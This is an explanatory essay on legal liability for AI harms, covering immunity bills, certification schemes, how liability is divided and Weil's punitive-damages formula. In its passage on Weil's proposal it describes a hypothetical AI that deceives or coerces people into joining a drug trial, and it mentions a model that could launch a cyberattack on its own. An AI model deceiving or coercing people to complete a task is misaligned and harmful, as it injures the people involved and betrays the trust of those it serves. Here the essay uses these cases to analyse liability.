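SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), offered immunity without requiring any such approval. Under the bill, a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release, would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

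Supporters of the bill reasonably argued that claims after a catastrophe could bankrupt a company, and that a developer can't know in advance what a jury will think it should have done. A clear list of steps tells the developer what to do, and immunity gives it a reason to follow them. OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) quotes its spokesperson, Jamie Radice, saying that such approaches focus on "reducing the risk of serious harm" while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Another representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements".

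Certainty is worth paying for if the required steps make a catastrophe much less likely, but the bill's steps were very weak:

- The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, and had to state "whether and how" outsiders would assess the model. A developer could answer that they wouldn't.
- It had to describe how the developer would monitor a model that it deployed itself, but the immunity depended only on following the protocol "prior to the release". Read literally, the developer could then stop monitoring and keep its immunity.
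- A new model needed neither document if the developer did not reasonably foresee a material difference from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way.
- A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code of practice, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The bill did not require the models to pass.

The bill also allowed redactions to protect "proprietary information", without SB 53's duty to explain them and keep the full text for five years.

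The hypothetical developer that skipped its promised evaluation would have lost this immunity because it broke its protocol before release. It could have kept the immunity by never promising the evaluation. The bill would therefore have given developers a much stronger incentive to make vague promises than SB 53 does, since a vague protocol could save a company billions of dollars in damages under the bill, compared with a $1 million fine under SB 53.

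SB 3444's threshold also removed the threat of damages for carelessness where the harm was greatest, leaving victims, their insurers or taxpayers with the bill. Suppose a careless developer's model helps a terrorist, and each seriously injured person has a claim worth $5 million. With 99 victims, the developer could owe $495 million, but with 100 it would owe nothing. The ARCH Act also changes liability abruptly at a threshold, but in the opposite direction, since the hundredth death makes it easier for families to recover damages.

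Illinois also could not have offered much certainty by itself, because people injured in other states could often sue there under local law, which SB 3444 would not have changed. Only Congress could give developers the same protection in every state.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Its representative Cesar Fernandez said that transparency legislation should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). The bill did not pass, and the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which preserves existing remedies. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed SB 315 before it passed the legislature.

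OpenAI has since changed its public position. In its federal plan of June 2026, the company supports liability for severe harms without a blanket safe harbour, or general immunity. Khan points out that the plan states this as a single principle and leaves lawmakers to turn it into a workable standard. The plan does not clearly rule out a bill like SB 3444, because supporters could argue that the bill's immunity is conditional and therefore not "blanket".

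### Certification in return for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who choose to be certified as meeting a "heightened standard of care" receive protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Private bodies, which the government would authorise and oversee, would certify the developers.

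Ball considers a central regulator too slow for a technology that changes quickly. Several private bodies could try different methods and compete on cost and technical standards. They would examine the whole company instead of a single model, because developers update models constantly. The protection would not cover civil rights or consumer protection law.

The two proposals would block different claims. The table applies to a developer that was careless but not reckless and had met the conditions of each scheme.

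| Harm | SB 3444 | Ball's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses the model to shut down one hospital | Claim survives | Claim blocked |
| A terrorist uses it to make a biological weapon that kills 200 people | Claim blocked | Claim blocked |
| The model launches a cyberattack on its own, and 200 people are seriously injured | Claim blocked | Claim survives |
| A chatbot encourages a user's suicide | Claim survives | Depends on whether the user misused it |

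Ball's proposal keeps developers responsible for what their models do unprompted, which they are best placed to control. But the hospital would lose its claim, even if the developer could have prevented the attack cheaply. That is justified only if certification prevents more attacks than the threat of lawsuits would. Whether it does depends on the certifiers, and developers would have a reason to choose the least demanding one. Ball anticipates this "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it.

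The scheme will also attract developers only if liability law is strong. Suppose certification costs a developer $10 million a year. The developer will join if it expects to pay $30 million a year in misuse claims, but not if it expects to pay only $3 million because courts dismiss most of those claims on the ground that a criminal was responsible. A legislature that wanted developers to seek certification might first have to make them more clearly liable for foreseeable misuse.

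The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would instead give immunity to the licensed verifiers that assess AI models. A verifier could not be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The victim would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. If a verifier was careless, the government could revoke its licence, but victims could not recover damages from the verifier.

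Small assessment firms may need immunity before they will agree to examine models that could cause billions of dollars in damage. That immunity is easier to defend while the developer remains liable, because victims can still sue the developer. If Congress combined it with Ball's protection for developers, a certified developer and its verifier could both be careless about the same foreseeable misuse, and neither would owe the victims anything.

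## How liability is divided among developers, deployers and users

Carelessness by several parties can contribute to an AI accident. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a supply chain in which the developer knows how its model tends to fail, the deployer (a business that offers or uses the model in its own service) knows where the model will operate, and users know what they want from it but may not know its weaknesses.

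Suppose a chain of clinics uses a developer's model to recommend drug doses. The developer missed a fault in the model, the clinics dropped a pharmacist's check to save money, and a self-employed doctor ignored a warning on the screen. Patients lose $100 million. A jury finds the developer 50 per cent responsible, the clinics 30 per cent and the doctor 20 per cent, but the doctor is bankrupt and uninsured.

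### Who bears the missing share

Under proportionate liability, the developer pays $50 million, the clinics pay $30 million, and the patients never recover the doctor's $20 million. Under joint and several liability, the patients can collect the whole $100 million from either the developer or the clinics. Whichever pays can then bring a *contribution claim*, a suit to make the other wrongdoers pay their shares. American law usually divides an insolvent party's share among the others in proportion to their fault, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The developer would bear $12.5 million of the doctor's share and the clinics $7.5 million.

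| | Developer pays | Clinics pay | Patients go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $50 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| Joint and several liability | $62.5 million | $37.5 million | Nothing |
| Proportionate, if the clinics are also insolvent | $50 million | Nothing | $50 million |
| Joint and several, if the clinics are also insolvent | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |

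The argument for joint liability is that a careless company should bear the risk of another wrongdoer's bankruptcy before an innocent patient does. But a company with 1 per cent of the fault could then owe the entire loss because it is the only wrongdoer with money.

Many states mix joint and proportionate liability. California applies joint liability to economic losses, such as medical bills, but generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain. If $40 million of the patients' loss were non-economic, they would not recover $8 million of it. New York has a similar rule for defendants with 50 per cent of the fault or less, so one more percentage point of fault could make the developer jointly liable for the whole loss. Illinois generally imposes full joint liability from 25 per cent, a threshold that both the developer and the clinics exceed.

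These thresholds require a precision that juries may not have. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented AI accidents, and 36 per cent of those in the analysis put some blame on the AI system itself, which can't pay damages. When the researchers removed that option, some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim in 73 per cent of these cases, instead of all going to the company behind the system. Three participants who had started with identical percentages for the same accident ended up giving the company 55, 47 and 30 per cent. Under proportionate liability for a $100 million loss, the highest and lowest of these shares differ by $25 million.

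The researchers recommend joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI. This would help victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves. In the researchers' experiment, few participants changed their findings after learning how the rule worked, which suggests that jurors wouldn't invent fault just to make a company pay. But the researchers didn't tell participants whether the user had any money, so the experiment didn't fully test whether jurors would do this.

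### Contribution and indemnity

Contribution claims cost money and can fail. If the clinics settle with the patients early for $10 million and a California court finds that the settlement was in good faith, the court will bar the developer from seeking contribution from the clinics. The developer could then owe most of the remaining $90 million. But a judge can reject a settlement that is far below the clinics' likely share.

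Companies can also divide the loss in advance through an *indemnity clause*, in which one promises to cover the other's liability. If the clinics had indemnified the developer, they could bear all $100 million. The clause doesn't bind the patients, who can still sue the developer, so the developer takes the risk that the clinics can't pay.

An indemnity makes sense if the party giving it controls the risk. A developer could reasonably ask for one from a deployer that insists on removing a safeguard. But the clinics can't inspect how the developer trained its model, and they may have to accept its standard contract. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would void clauses that make anyone other than a frontier developer cover a developer's liability under the Act.

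A developer can still raise its prices if the indemnity clause is void. In one version of the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), making the developer liable raises its fees but leaves safety investment and profits unchanged. But higher fees spread the cost among all the developer's customers, whereas an indemnity could bankrupt one of them. Competition would also limit the increase if a rival had a safer AI model and fewer claims to pay.

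### When the user is a criminal

A court may treat a user's deliberate misuse as a *superseding cause*, which breaks the chain of causation and relieves a negligent developer of liability. If the misuse was foreseeable enough that the developer remains liable, it can still reduce the developer's share of the damages.

Suppose a jury in the hospital case assigns 80 per cent of the fault to the attacker who shut down the computers, 12 per cent to the developer and 8 per cent to the deployer. If the loss is $100 million and nobody can find the attacker, the hospital recovers $20 million under proportionate liability. Under joint liability it recovers everything, and the developer bears $60 million, five times what it would owe under proportionate liability.

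The third *Restatement of Torts* makes a party that carelessly failed to protect someone from a specific intentional wrong jointly liable for the wrongdoer's share. This seems harsh, but otherwise a developer would pay less the more wicked the attacker was, even if the whole purpose of the missing safeguard was to stop attackers. The rule is sensible for safeguards against misuse, but less suitable where the attacker used an ordinary ability, such as translation, that no reasonable developer would have blocked.

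### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should place losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. If only one chain of clinics uses a model, that party may be the chain, as the deployer. Suppose a pharmacist's check costs the chain $500,000 and correcting the model costs the developer $5 million. If 40 similar chains use the model, their checks cost $20 million in total, so the developer can prevent the harm for less.

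The pharmacist might also catch errors that the developer couldn't foresee, so both precautions may be worthwhile. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can reduce a risk, any of them that isn't liable will invest too little in safety.

Dividing a loss can weaken incentives too. Suppose a $60 million repair to the model would prevent a $100 million loss. A strictly liable developer that always expects to pay half would save only $50 million, so it would skip the repair. Under a negligence rule, a careless developer would bear the whole loss if everyone else had taken care, so the repair would be worthwhile.

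In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) proposes assigning responsibility by tracing the human decisions behind an AI system, from its training objective to its deployment and the user's prompt. Each party's responsibility would depend on how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the result was. This would help a court identify the responsible parties, but Hilbert accepts that working out their exact shares remains a problem when many people build one system.

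### How the main proposals treat deployers

The clinics' liability would depend on which of several laws or bills applied. The table assumes the model was defective, the clinics hadn't modified it, and at least 500 patients suffered substantial injuries, enough for the ARCH Act to apply.

| Law or bill | Developer | Clinics | The doctor's missing $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act (model bill) | Owes the whole loss | Exempt under the Act | Developer bears it |
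| Frontier AI Product Liability Act (model bill) | Owes the whole loss | Owe the whole loss | Developer and clinics share it |
| AI LEAD Act (federal bill) | Owes the harm its product caused | Dismissed if the developer is in court and can pay | Unclear |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Owes the whole loss | Not liable under the directive | Developer bears it |

The ARCH Act exempts deployers only if they are independent of the developer, and patients could still sue the clinics for negligence. Jointly liable developers would divide the loss according to how much each contributed to the harm, including its contribution to the dangerous capability and to how the model was deployed.

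This suits catastrophes that begin with the model itself, but the Act gives the clinics little reason to keep their pharmacist. The Future of Life Institute's other model bill, the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, gives them more reason because it also makes deployers and distributors jointly liable.

Under the U.S. Senate's AI LEAD Act, a deployer is liable as a developer if it intentionally misuses the system or substantially modifies it in a way the developer hadn't authorised or reasonably anticipated. Dropping the pharmacist's check is neither intentional misuse nor such a modification, so the clinics would usually leave the federal case. But if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the clinics could have to pay everything it would have owed. They could then seek reimbursement, though a bankrupt developer could repay little.

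The bill's rule for cases where both parties are at fault is confusing. It makes each party "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint liability normally extends beyond a party's own portion, so a court might read this as proportionate liability.

European law covers companies that supply parts in more detail. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a company that sells a dosing tool is liable for a defective model inside it. The model's developer is jointly liable as the component's maker, unless it proves that the tool's design or the toolmaker's instructions caused the defect. A third party's misconduct doesn't reduce what either owes the victim. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market also counts as a manufacturer.

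Colorado has chosen something closer to proportionate liability, but only for discrimination claims over automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* divides fault between developers and deployers and creates no new joint liability. It doesn't hold developers liable for uses they neither intended nor marketed, and it voids contract clauses that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. The law takes effect in January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

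#### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't recall the copies or restore safeguards that someone removes. The ARCH Act limits liability for such releases to five years, but its general rule also covers developers that release weights and has no time limit. The bill doesn't specify which provision prevails after five years, so these developers may still be liable.

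The Act also does not cover a small company that removes a model's safeguards, unless that company is itself a frontier developer. If a catastrophe follows, the original developer would owe the whole loss and could seek contribution under the Act only from other frontier developers.

Holding the original developer liable for foreseeable tampering is reasonable, because it chose to release the model in a way it couldn't reverse. But five years of strict liability for strangers' conduct could end the release of highly capable open models, which outside researchers use to study safety. A narrower rule could make the developer liable for dangerous abilities that proper testing, including tests with the safeguards removed, would have revealed before release.

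The EU directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such a model into a commercial product is still liable for the model's defects, so it has a reason to test the model.

### When nobody knows whose model it was

All these rules assume that the victim can identify the model. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a Supreme Court of California case, Judith Sindell couldn't identify the maker of the drug that had allegedly caused her tumour. Her mother had taken the drug, DES, to prevent miscarriage while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and the harm took many years to appear.

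The court began with *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man and nobody could tell whose shot hit him. Each hunter was liable unless he could prove that his shot had not hit the man. Both hunters were in court, but only five drug companies remained in Sindell's appeal, and the responsible company might not have been one of them.

The court therefore created *market-share liability*. If the claimant sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug, each would pay a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it couldn't have made the dose in question. The dissenting judges objected that a company could have to pay even if it probably hadn't caused the injury. The majority answered that, over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own product had done.

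The Supreme Court of California later held in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) that each company owed only its own share. If the companies in court had 80 per cent of the market, the claimant would recover 80 per cent of the loss. *Causality and Association* (2007), a paper on statistical and legal proof, reports that courts had begun to move away from the market-share approach.

Market shares would be a poor guide for dividing liability if several AI models might have helped an attacker. Doses of the drug DES were interchangeable, but models differ in their abilities and safeguards. Suppose three models are equally capable of helping with an attack, and attackers choose among them in the same proportions as ordinary users.

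| Model | Share of use | Dangerous requests it answers | Payment by market share | Payment by share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 in 1,000 | $60 million | $4.4 million |
| B | 30% | 1 in 100 | $30 million | $22.1 million |
| C | 10% | 1 in 10 | $10 million | $73.5 million |

The last column shows a $100 million loss divided in proportion to each model's share of use multiplied by the fraction of dangerous requests it answers. Developers with good safeguards pay less under this method, whereas dividing the loss by market share makes the safest developer pay the most. C's developer probably still pays too little, because real attackers would look for the weakest safeguards.

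A bigger difficulty is that Sindell's mother certainly took some manufacturer's DES, but an attacker may have used no AI model, or learned nothing from one that a search engine wouldn't have provided. Errors in dividing liability also can't even out over a single catastrophe. Dividing losses by risk could work for thousands of similar frauds if investigators could show that AI had made them possible. For one large attack, courts should first look for the records of models that ran on developers' servers. If those records showed that two models had given the attacker the same crucial help, the rule about the two hunters would fit better than market shares.

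### When executives pay personally

Executives aren't normally liable for their company's debts. An officer who personally takes part in a wrong, for example by ordering staff to falsify a safety test, can be liable to the people it injures, but holding a senior title isn't enough. Florida's suit names Sam Altman alongside OpenAI, so the state will have to connect him to the alleged conduct.

Some US criminal law goes further. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the violation and hadn't done so. He was fined $250. The AI safety laws have no equivalent rule.

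Shareholders can also sue directors and officers on the company's behalf for ignoring serious risks, but they generally have to prove bad faith. Boeing's directors settled such a case over the 737 MAX in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing rather than to the crash victims' families.

The two Future of Life Institute bills might reach executives more directly. Their definition of a developer includes anyone who controls one through day-to-day managerial authority over model development or release, but excludes passive investors and board members without that authority. Under the ARCH Act, an executive who ran model development could therefore be liable for the entire cost of a catastrophe even if they had not been careless.

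The best argument for personal liability is that a company's fine may cost the manager who chose the breach nothing. Suppose an executive at the hypothetical developer earns a $5 million bonus for skipping the evaluation. If the executive had a 20 per cent chance of having to pay a personal penalty, it would have to exceed $25 million to outweigh the bonus. Few managers could pay that much, but a regulator could also ban them from running a frontier developer, which would hurt even a manager without savings.

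Critics reply that companies will buy insurance for their executives or reimburse them, and that prosecutors may pursue whoever left the clearest evidence rather than whoever made the decision. In the Boeing case, prosecutors charged Mark Forkner, one of the company's technical pilots, but a jury acquitted him in 2022. Personal liability could also discourage careful people from taking charge of safety, or encourage executives to avoid learning about risks.

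These objections are strong against strict personal liability. The threat of a $100 billion judgment deters an individual little more than the threat of a $100 million one, since either would bankrupt them. The objections are weaker against penalties for an officer who knowingly approves a breach or signs a false safety statement. A law could require a named executive to certify that the company had completed its promised evaluations, as Facebook's chief executive had to certify privacy compliance. An executive who knowingly signed a false certificate could lose their bonus and job, and the law could forbid the company from compensating them for the loss.

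## Punitive damages and their limits

An American jury can order a defendant to pay punitive damages as well as compensation, but not for ordinary carelessness. Most states require malice, fraud or reckless disregard for other people's safety, and many require stronger proof than for an ordinary claim. Florida requires "clear and convincing" evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and its courts compare the necessary conduct to manslaughter, as the business-friendly Washington Legal Foundation (2026) stressed in a brief supporting Tesla. In California, a company owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent committed or approved the wrong.

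A jury might award punitive damages against the hypothetical developer if an executive knew the untested model could be dangerous and launched it anyway, but it could not if the staff simply forgot to run the evaluation. A developer that ran every reasonable test and still caused a disaster might owe compensation under strict liability, but normally nothing more.

Most European legal systems don't award punitive damages, because they leave punishment to the state. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to enforce the punitive part of a Californian judgment. France's highest civil court held in 2010 that such awards are acceptable in principle, but refused to enforce one that was out of proportion to the loss. English courts allow "exemplary" damages in a few situations, including when a defendant calculated that its profit would exceed any compensation it would have to pay. The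 EU's revised Product Liability Directive provides only compensation, so further deterrence in the EU has to come mainly from fines.

### Malice and the chance of escape

There are two separate reasons to charge a defendant more than the victim's loss. One is that it behaved badly. The other is that it usually escapes liability, so when it is held liable, it should pay the harm divided by the probability of liability.

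Suppose two developers each cause a $10 million loss. The first lied to its customers about a danger, and the lie was certain to come out. The second was careless, and victims can trace that kind of harm to its source only one time in four. Deterrence requires no punitive damages from the first developer, because it always pays for the harm, although many people would want to punish the lie. The second should pay $40 million when the harm is traced to it, including $30 million in punitive damages, even though it did not act maliciously. A court that awarded punitive damages only for malice would award them in the wrong case for the purpose of deterrence.

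Punitive damages can punish blameworthy conduct and deter conduct that ordinary damages deter too little. Both reasons often apply to the same case, because a company that hides a breach is both more blameworthy and harder to catch. For the most serious AI risks, only the deterrence reason may apply, because a developer may take those risks in good faith but could never pay for the harm.

### Weil's proposal

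Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, notes that compensation works only if someone can collect it. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt after paying a small part of the damages. Weil therefore proposes that when a model causes a smaller, related accident, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked, even if nobody was malicious or reckless.

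In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The company presumably thought the system was trustworthy, or it would not have deployed it. The same tendency to deceive could have done far more damage in another setting.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil's summary for a technical audience, gives a formula for each claimant's punitive damages, *S*:

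*S* = *N* × (*CP* ÷ *CT*) × (*EP* ÷ *EA*)

- *N* is the expected harm, at the time of training or release, from catastrophes too large to compensate.
- *CP* is the claimant's own compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total harm that the developer's conduct can be expected to cause and that courts can compensate.
- *EP* is an elasticity. It measures how far the catastrophic risk falls when precautions reduce the claimant's kind of injury. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, *EP* is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2.
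- *EA* is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

The formula divides *N* among the claimants, giving larger shares to those with larger losses and to those whose kind of accident is more closely tied to the catastrophe.

The hypothetical developer's early release added a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, so *N* is $100 million. Suppose the release also causes $20 million in predictable, compensable harm. Patients in a drug trial like Weil's lose $5 million, and businesses that relied on bad tax advice lose $15 million. Making the model more honest would prevent many of the patients' injuries and remove much of the catastrophic risk, so the elasticity for the patients' losses is 0.7. Correcting the model's knowledge of tax law would do little to reduce the catastrophic risk, so the elasticity for the businesses' losses is 0.1. The average elasticity, weighted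 by losses, is 0.25.

| | Trial patients | Tax customers |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages (*CP*) | $5 million | $15 million |
| Share of compensable harm (*CP* ÷ *CT*) | 25% | 75% |
| Relative elasticity (*EP* ÷ *EA*) | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Punitive damages (*S*) | $70 million | $30 million |
| Punitive damages as a multiple of the loss | 14 | 2 |

The punitive awards total $100 million, equal to the catastrophic risk. The developer would pay $120 million in all, three times its $40 million gain from launching early. The punitive total matches the risk only if the court weights the average elasticity by the losses, a detail missing from Weil's summary.

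*N* depends heavily on the threshold above which harm counts as too large to compensate. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil estimated that the largest insurance policies cover around $10 billion, but his paper had used a threshold of $1 trillion. With the $1 trillion threshold, the $100 billion catastrophe would not count towards *N*. Weil would start with a low threshold and raise it for a company that proves it can insure itself for more. That seems right, because the company is in the best position to show what cover it can buy.

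Damages become much larger when they include the risk of extinction. In the interview, Weil gave the example of a model with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths and a one in a million chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, roughly the value that US regulators use, the expected harm from the first risk is $1 billion. The expected harm from the second is $80 billion, even if the court counts only the eight billion people now alive. The hypothetical developer could not pay $81 billion either, so the proposal does not solve the problem of unpayable damages for risks of that size.

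### Estimating a catastrophe that never happened

Weil would use evaluations of the model to estimate *N*, which critics might say no court can calculate. For each route to a catastrophe, experts would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it, and then the chance that a capable model would follow that route. If the first is 2 per cent and the second 5 per cent, the combined chance is one in 1,000, and a $100 billion catastrophe adds $100 million to *N*. The total across all routes is a minimum, since experts may have missed some.

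The estimate should reflect what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have thought at the time of release. The accident may help show which routes to examine or what the developer should have known, but the jury should not treat it as if everyone had foreseen it.

Opposing experts would disagree widely. Weil replies that juries already put a figure on pain and suffering, and that they don't need to be accurate in each case. A developer decides how careful to be based on what it expects to pay, so errors matter little if juries don't systematically set figures too high or too low.

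This reply works for modest errors, but estimates of catastrophic risk can easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. Suppose the true *N* is $100 million, and juries are equally likely to choose $1 million or $10 billion. The average award is then about $5 billion, 50 times too much. There may also be too few cases for the errors to average out before one bankrupts a defendant. A legislature could reduce this problem by publishing standard values for juries to apply to particular dangerous capabilities.

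The developer also controls much of the evidence. The evaluation that the hypothetical developer skipped would have been one of the best sources for *N*. A rule that lets a court hold missing records against a developer, like the one in the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, would help.

### Removing the warnings and keeping the risk

A developer that pays for catastrophic risk only after a small accident might concentrate on preventing small accidents. For example, it could stop its model from running drug trials but leave the model as deceptive as before.

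Part of Weil's answer comes from how the formula is structured. If the hypothetical developer halved both kinds of accident, compensatory damages would fall from $20 million to $10 million, but the remaining claimants would still divide the same $100 million. The developer could reduce that sum only by reducing the catastrophic risk, and it would benefit from doing so even if the number of small accidents stayed the same.

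Weil's punitive awards would also depend on elasticity. He would ask what a developer with a strong reason to prevent a particular injury would do, and how much those measures would also reduce the larger risk. If the easiest way to protect patients is to ban the model's use in drug trials, the elasticity is low and the patients' punitive award would be small. The largest awards would go to victims of accidents that a developer can prevent only by making the model more trustworthy. This is the most useful idea in the proposal, though it requires a court to predict how engineers would respond to a threat of liability.

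The formula can still set punitive damages too low when an accident may not happen at all. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of any compensable accident, which would cost $20 million. Weil defines *CT* as the expected harm, which is $2 million here, but also suggests measuring it by the harm the system has actually done, which would be $20 million. If *CT* is $20 million, the developer pays $100 million in punitive damages one time in ten. That averages $10 million, a tenth of the $100 million risk it created. Using $2 million instead raises the award to $1 billion and the average to the correct $100 million.

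The choice also affects the incentive to hide warnings. If the developer cut the chance of an accident to one in 100 without making a catastrophe less likely, measuring the actual harm would lower its average punitive bill to $1 million. Using the expected harm would keep the average at $100 million, but only by raising the award to $10 billion, which the developer might be unable to pay. If no warning comes first, there is no case in which a court could award punitive damages, as Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. The proposal therefore works much better for risks such as deception, which would probably show up in small ways first, than for a model that behaves perfectly until it helps one terrorist.

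### Who should receive the money

The trial patients lost $5 million and would collect $75 million. Critics of punitive damages call this a windfall, and the prospect of one might encourage people to exaggerate minor injuries or their connection to a catastrophe. Weil suggests legislatures divert part of each award to an AI safety fund. Some states already take a share of punitive awards. Oregon generally takes 70 per cent.

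Diverting the money, however, gives both sides a reason to settle. If the fund took 75 per cent of the patients' punitive damages, they would keep $22.5 million after a win at trial, while the developer would pay $75 million. Any settlement between those figures would leave both sides better off and the fund with nothing. A legislature could require a court to approve settlements in these cases and give the fund a share. Victims should still keep enough to make a difficult lawsuit worth bringing, because the scheme depends on them to sue.

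Making a company pay for a disaster that never happened may also seem unfair. Weil answers that the company pays for the risk, which was real when it released the model. The law already penalises drunk drivers who get home safely. That comparison is more convincing for a developer that broke a rule than for a careful one, and Weil's scheme would charge both. For a careful developer, the payment is more like a tax on dangerous activity than a punishment, and calling it "punitive" may make courts less willing to accept it.

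### The constitutional ratio

Even a jury that calculated *N* correctly might not be allowed to award it. The US Constitution forbids states to take property without "due process of law", and the Supreme Court reads this as a limit on the size of punitive awards.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor had discovered that his new car had been repainted before he bought it. BMW's policy was not to disclose repairs that cost 3 per cent of the car's price or less. The jury put his loss at $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages, which the state's highest court halved. The Supreme Court found that $2 million, or 500 times the loss, was still "grossly excessive". A defendant must have fair notice of how severe a penalty could be, and the Court gave three guideposts for deciding whether it did:

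- how reprehensible the conduct was;
- the ratio of punitive damages to the actual or potential harm to the claimant;
- the civil penalties available for similar conduct.

The U.S. Supreme Court was more specific about the ratio of punitive damages to compensation in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). An insurer had refused to settle claims against a driver, promised him that his assets were safe, and then suggested he sell his house after he lost at trial. He and his wife won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Court struck down the punitive award and wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Where compensation is substantial, the limit may be as low as one to one. Higher ratios might be acceptable where a particularly egregious act causes only a small economic loss. *State Farm Mutual Automobile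 Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, a critical account of the decision, also notes the Court's view that an award of more than four times compensation might be close to the constitutional limit.

Utah's highest court had defended the $145 million award partly by citing testimony that the insurer would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. Under the deterrence formula, that probability would imply a total payment of $50 billion. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, so a low chance of detection can't justify an award far above the usual ratios.

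In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), which arose from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the Supreme Court cut punitive damages from $2.5 billion to $507.5 million, equal to the compensatory damages. The Court was applying maritime law, so the one-to-one limit is not a constitutional rule. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that the reasoning applies more widely because the Court drew the ratio from punitive awards across the country, and it lists five federal appeals courts that have imposed the same ratio outside maritime law. But *Exxon* concerned reckless conduct without malice or a profit motive, and the Court distinguished cases where wrongdoing is hard to detect. A developer that secretly skipped a test to make $40 million could therefore face a higher ratio.

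The table applies the possible limits to each group of claimants in the worked example.

| Highest ratio allowed | Trial patients | Tax customers | Total punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $70 million | $30 million | $100 million |
| 9 to 1 | $45 million | $30 million | $75 million |
| 4 to 1 | $20 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| 1 to 1 | $5 million | $15 million | $20 million |

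The limits reduce the patients' award most, although their injuries provide the most information about the catastrophic risk. At a one-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, the developer would pay $40 million in total, including compensation, which is exactly what it gained. With Weil's figures from the interview, *N* would be $81 billion, and a nine-to-one ratio would allow only $180 million in punitive damages, about 0.2 per cent of *N*.

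Judges apply these ratios to technology companies. In a racial harassment case against Tesla, a jury awarded $130 million in punitive damages. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reduced this to $13.5 million, nine times the compensation it allowed, because it found that was the most the Constitution permitted. The claimant rejected the reduced award and chose a new trial.

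A harder obstacle for Weil is that the law limits whose harm counts. The second guidepost includes *potential* harm, but only to the claimant. *State Farm* also bars courts from deciding other people's "hypothetical claims" when punishing a defendant. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who aren't part of the lawsuit. Nearly all the victims of the catastrophe Weil has in mind would be outside the lawsuit, and they haven't been injured yet.

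Under the third guidepost, low state penalties also make large punitive awards harder to defend. BMW faced a maximum fine of $2,000 in Alabama, and the Court counted this against the $2 million award. A developer ordered to pay $70 million could similarly cite SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. A legislature that raised the maximum fine would therefore make such awards easier to defend. It could also avoid the ratio cases by charging for catastrophic risk through a civil penalty. That penalty would go to the state and face the separate constitutional limit on fines. In the EU, a $100 million fine on the hypothetical developer would be well below the $600 million maximum.

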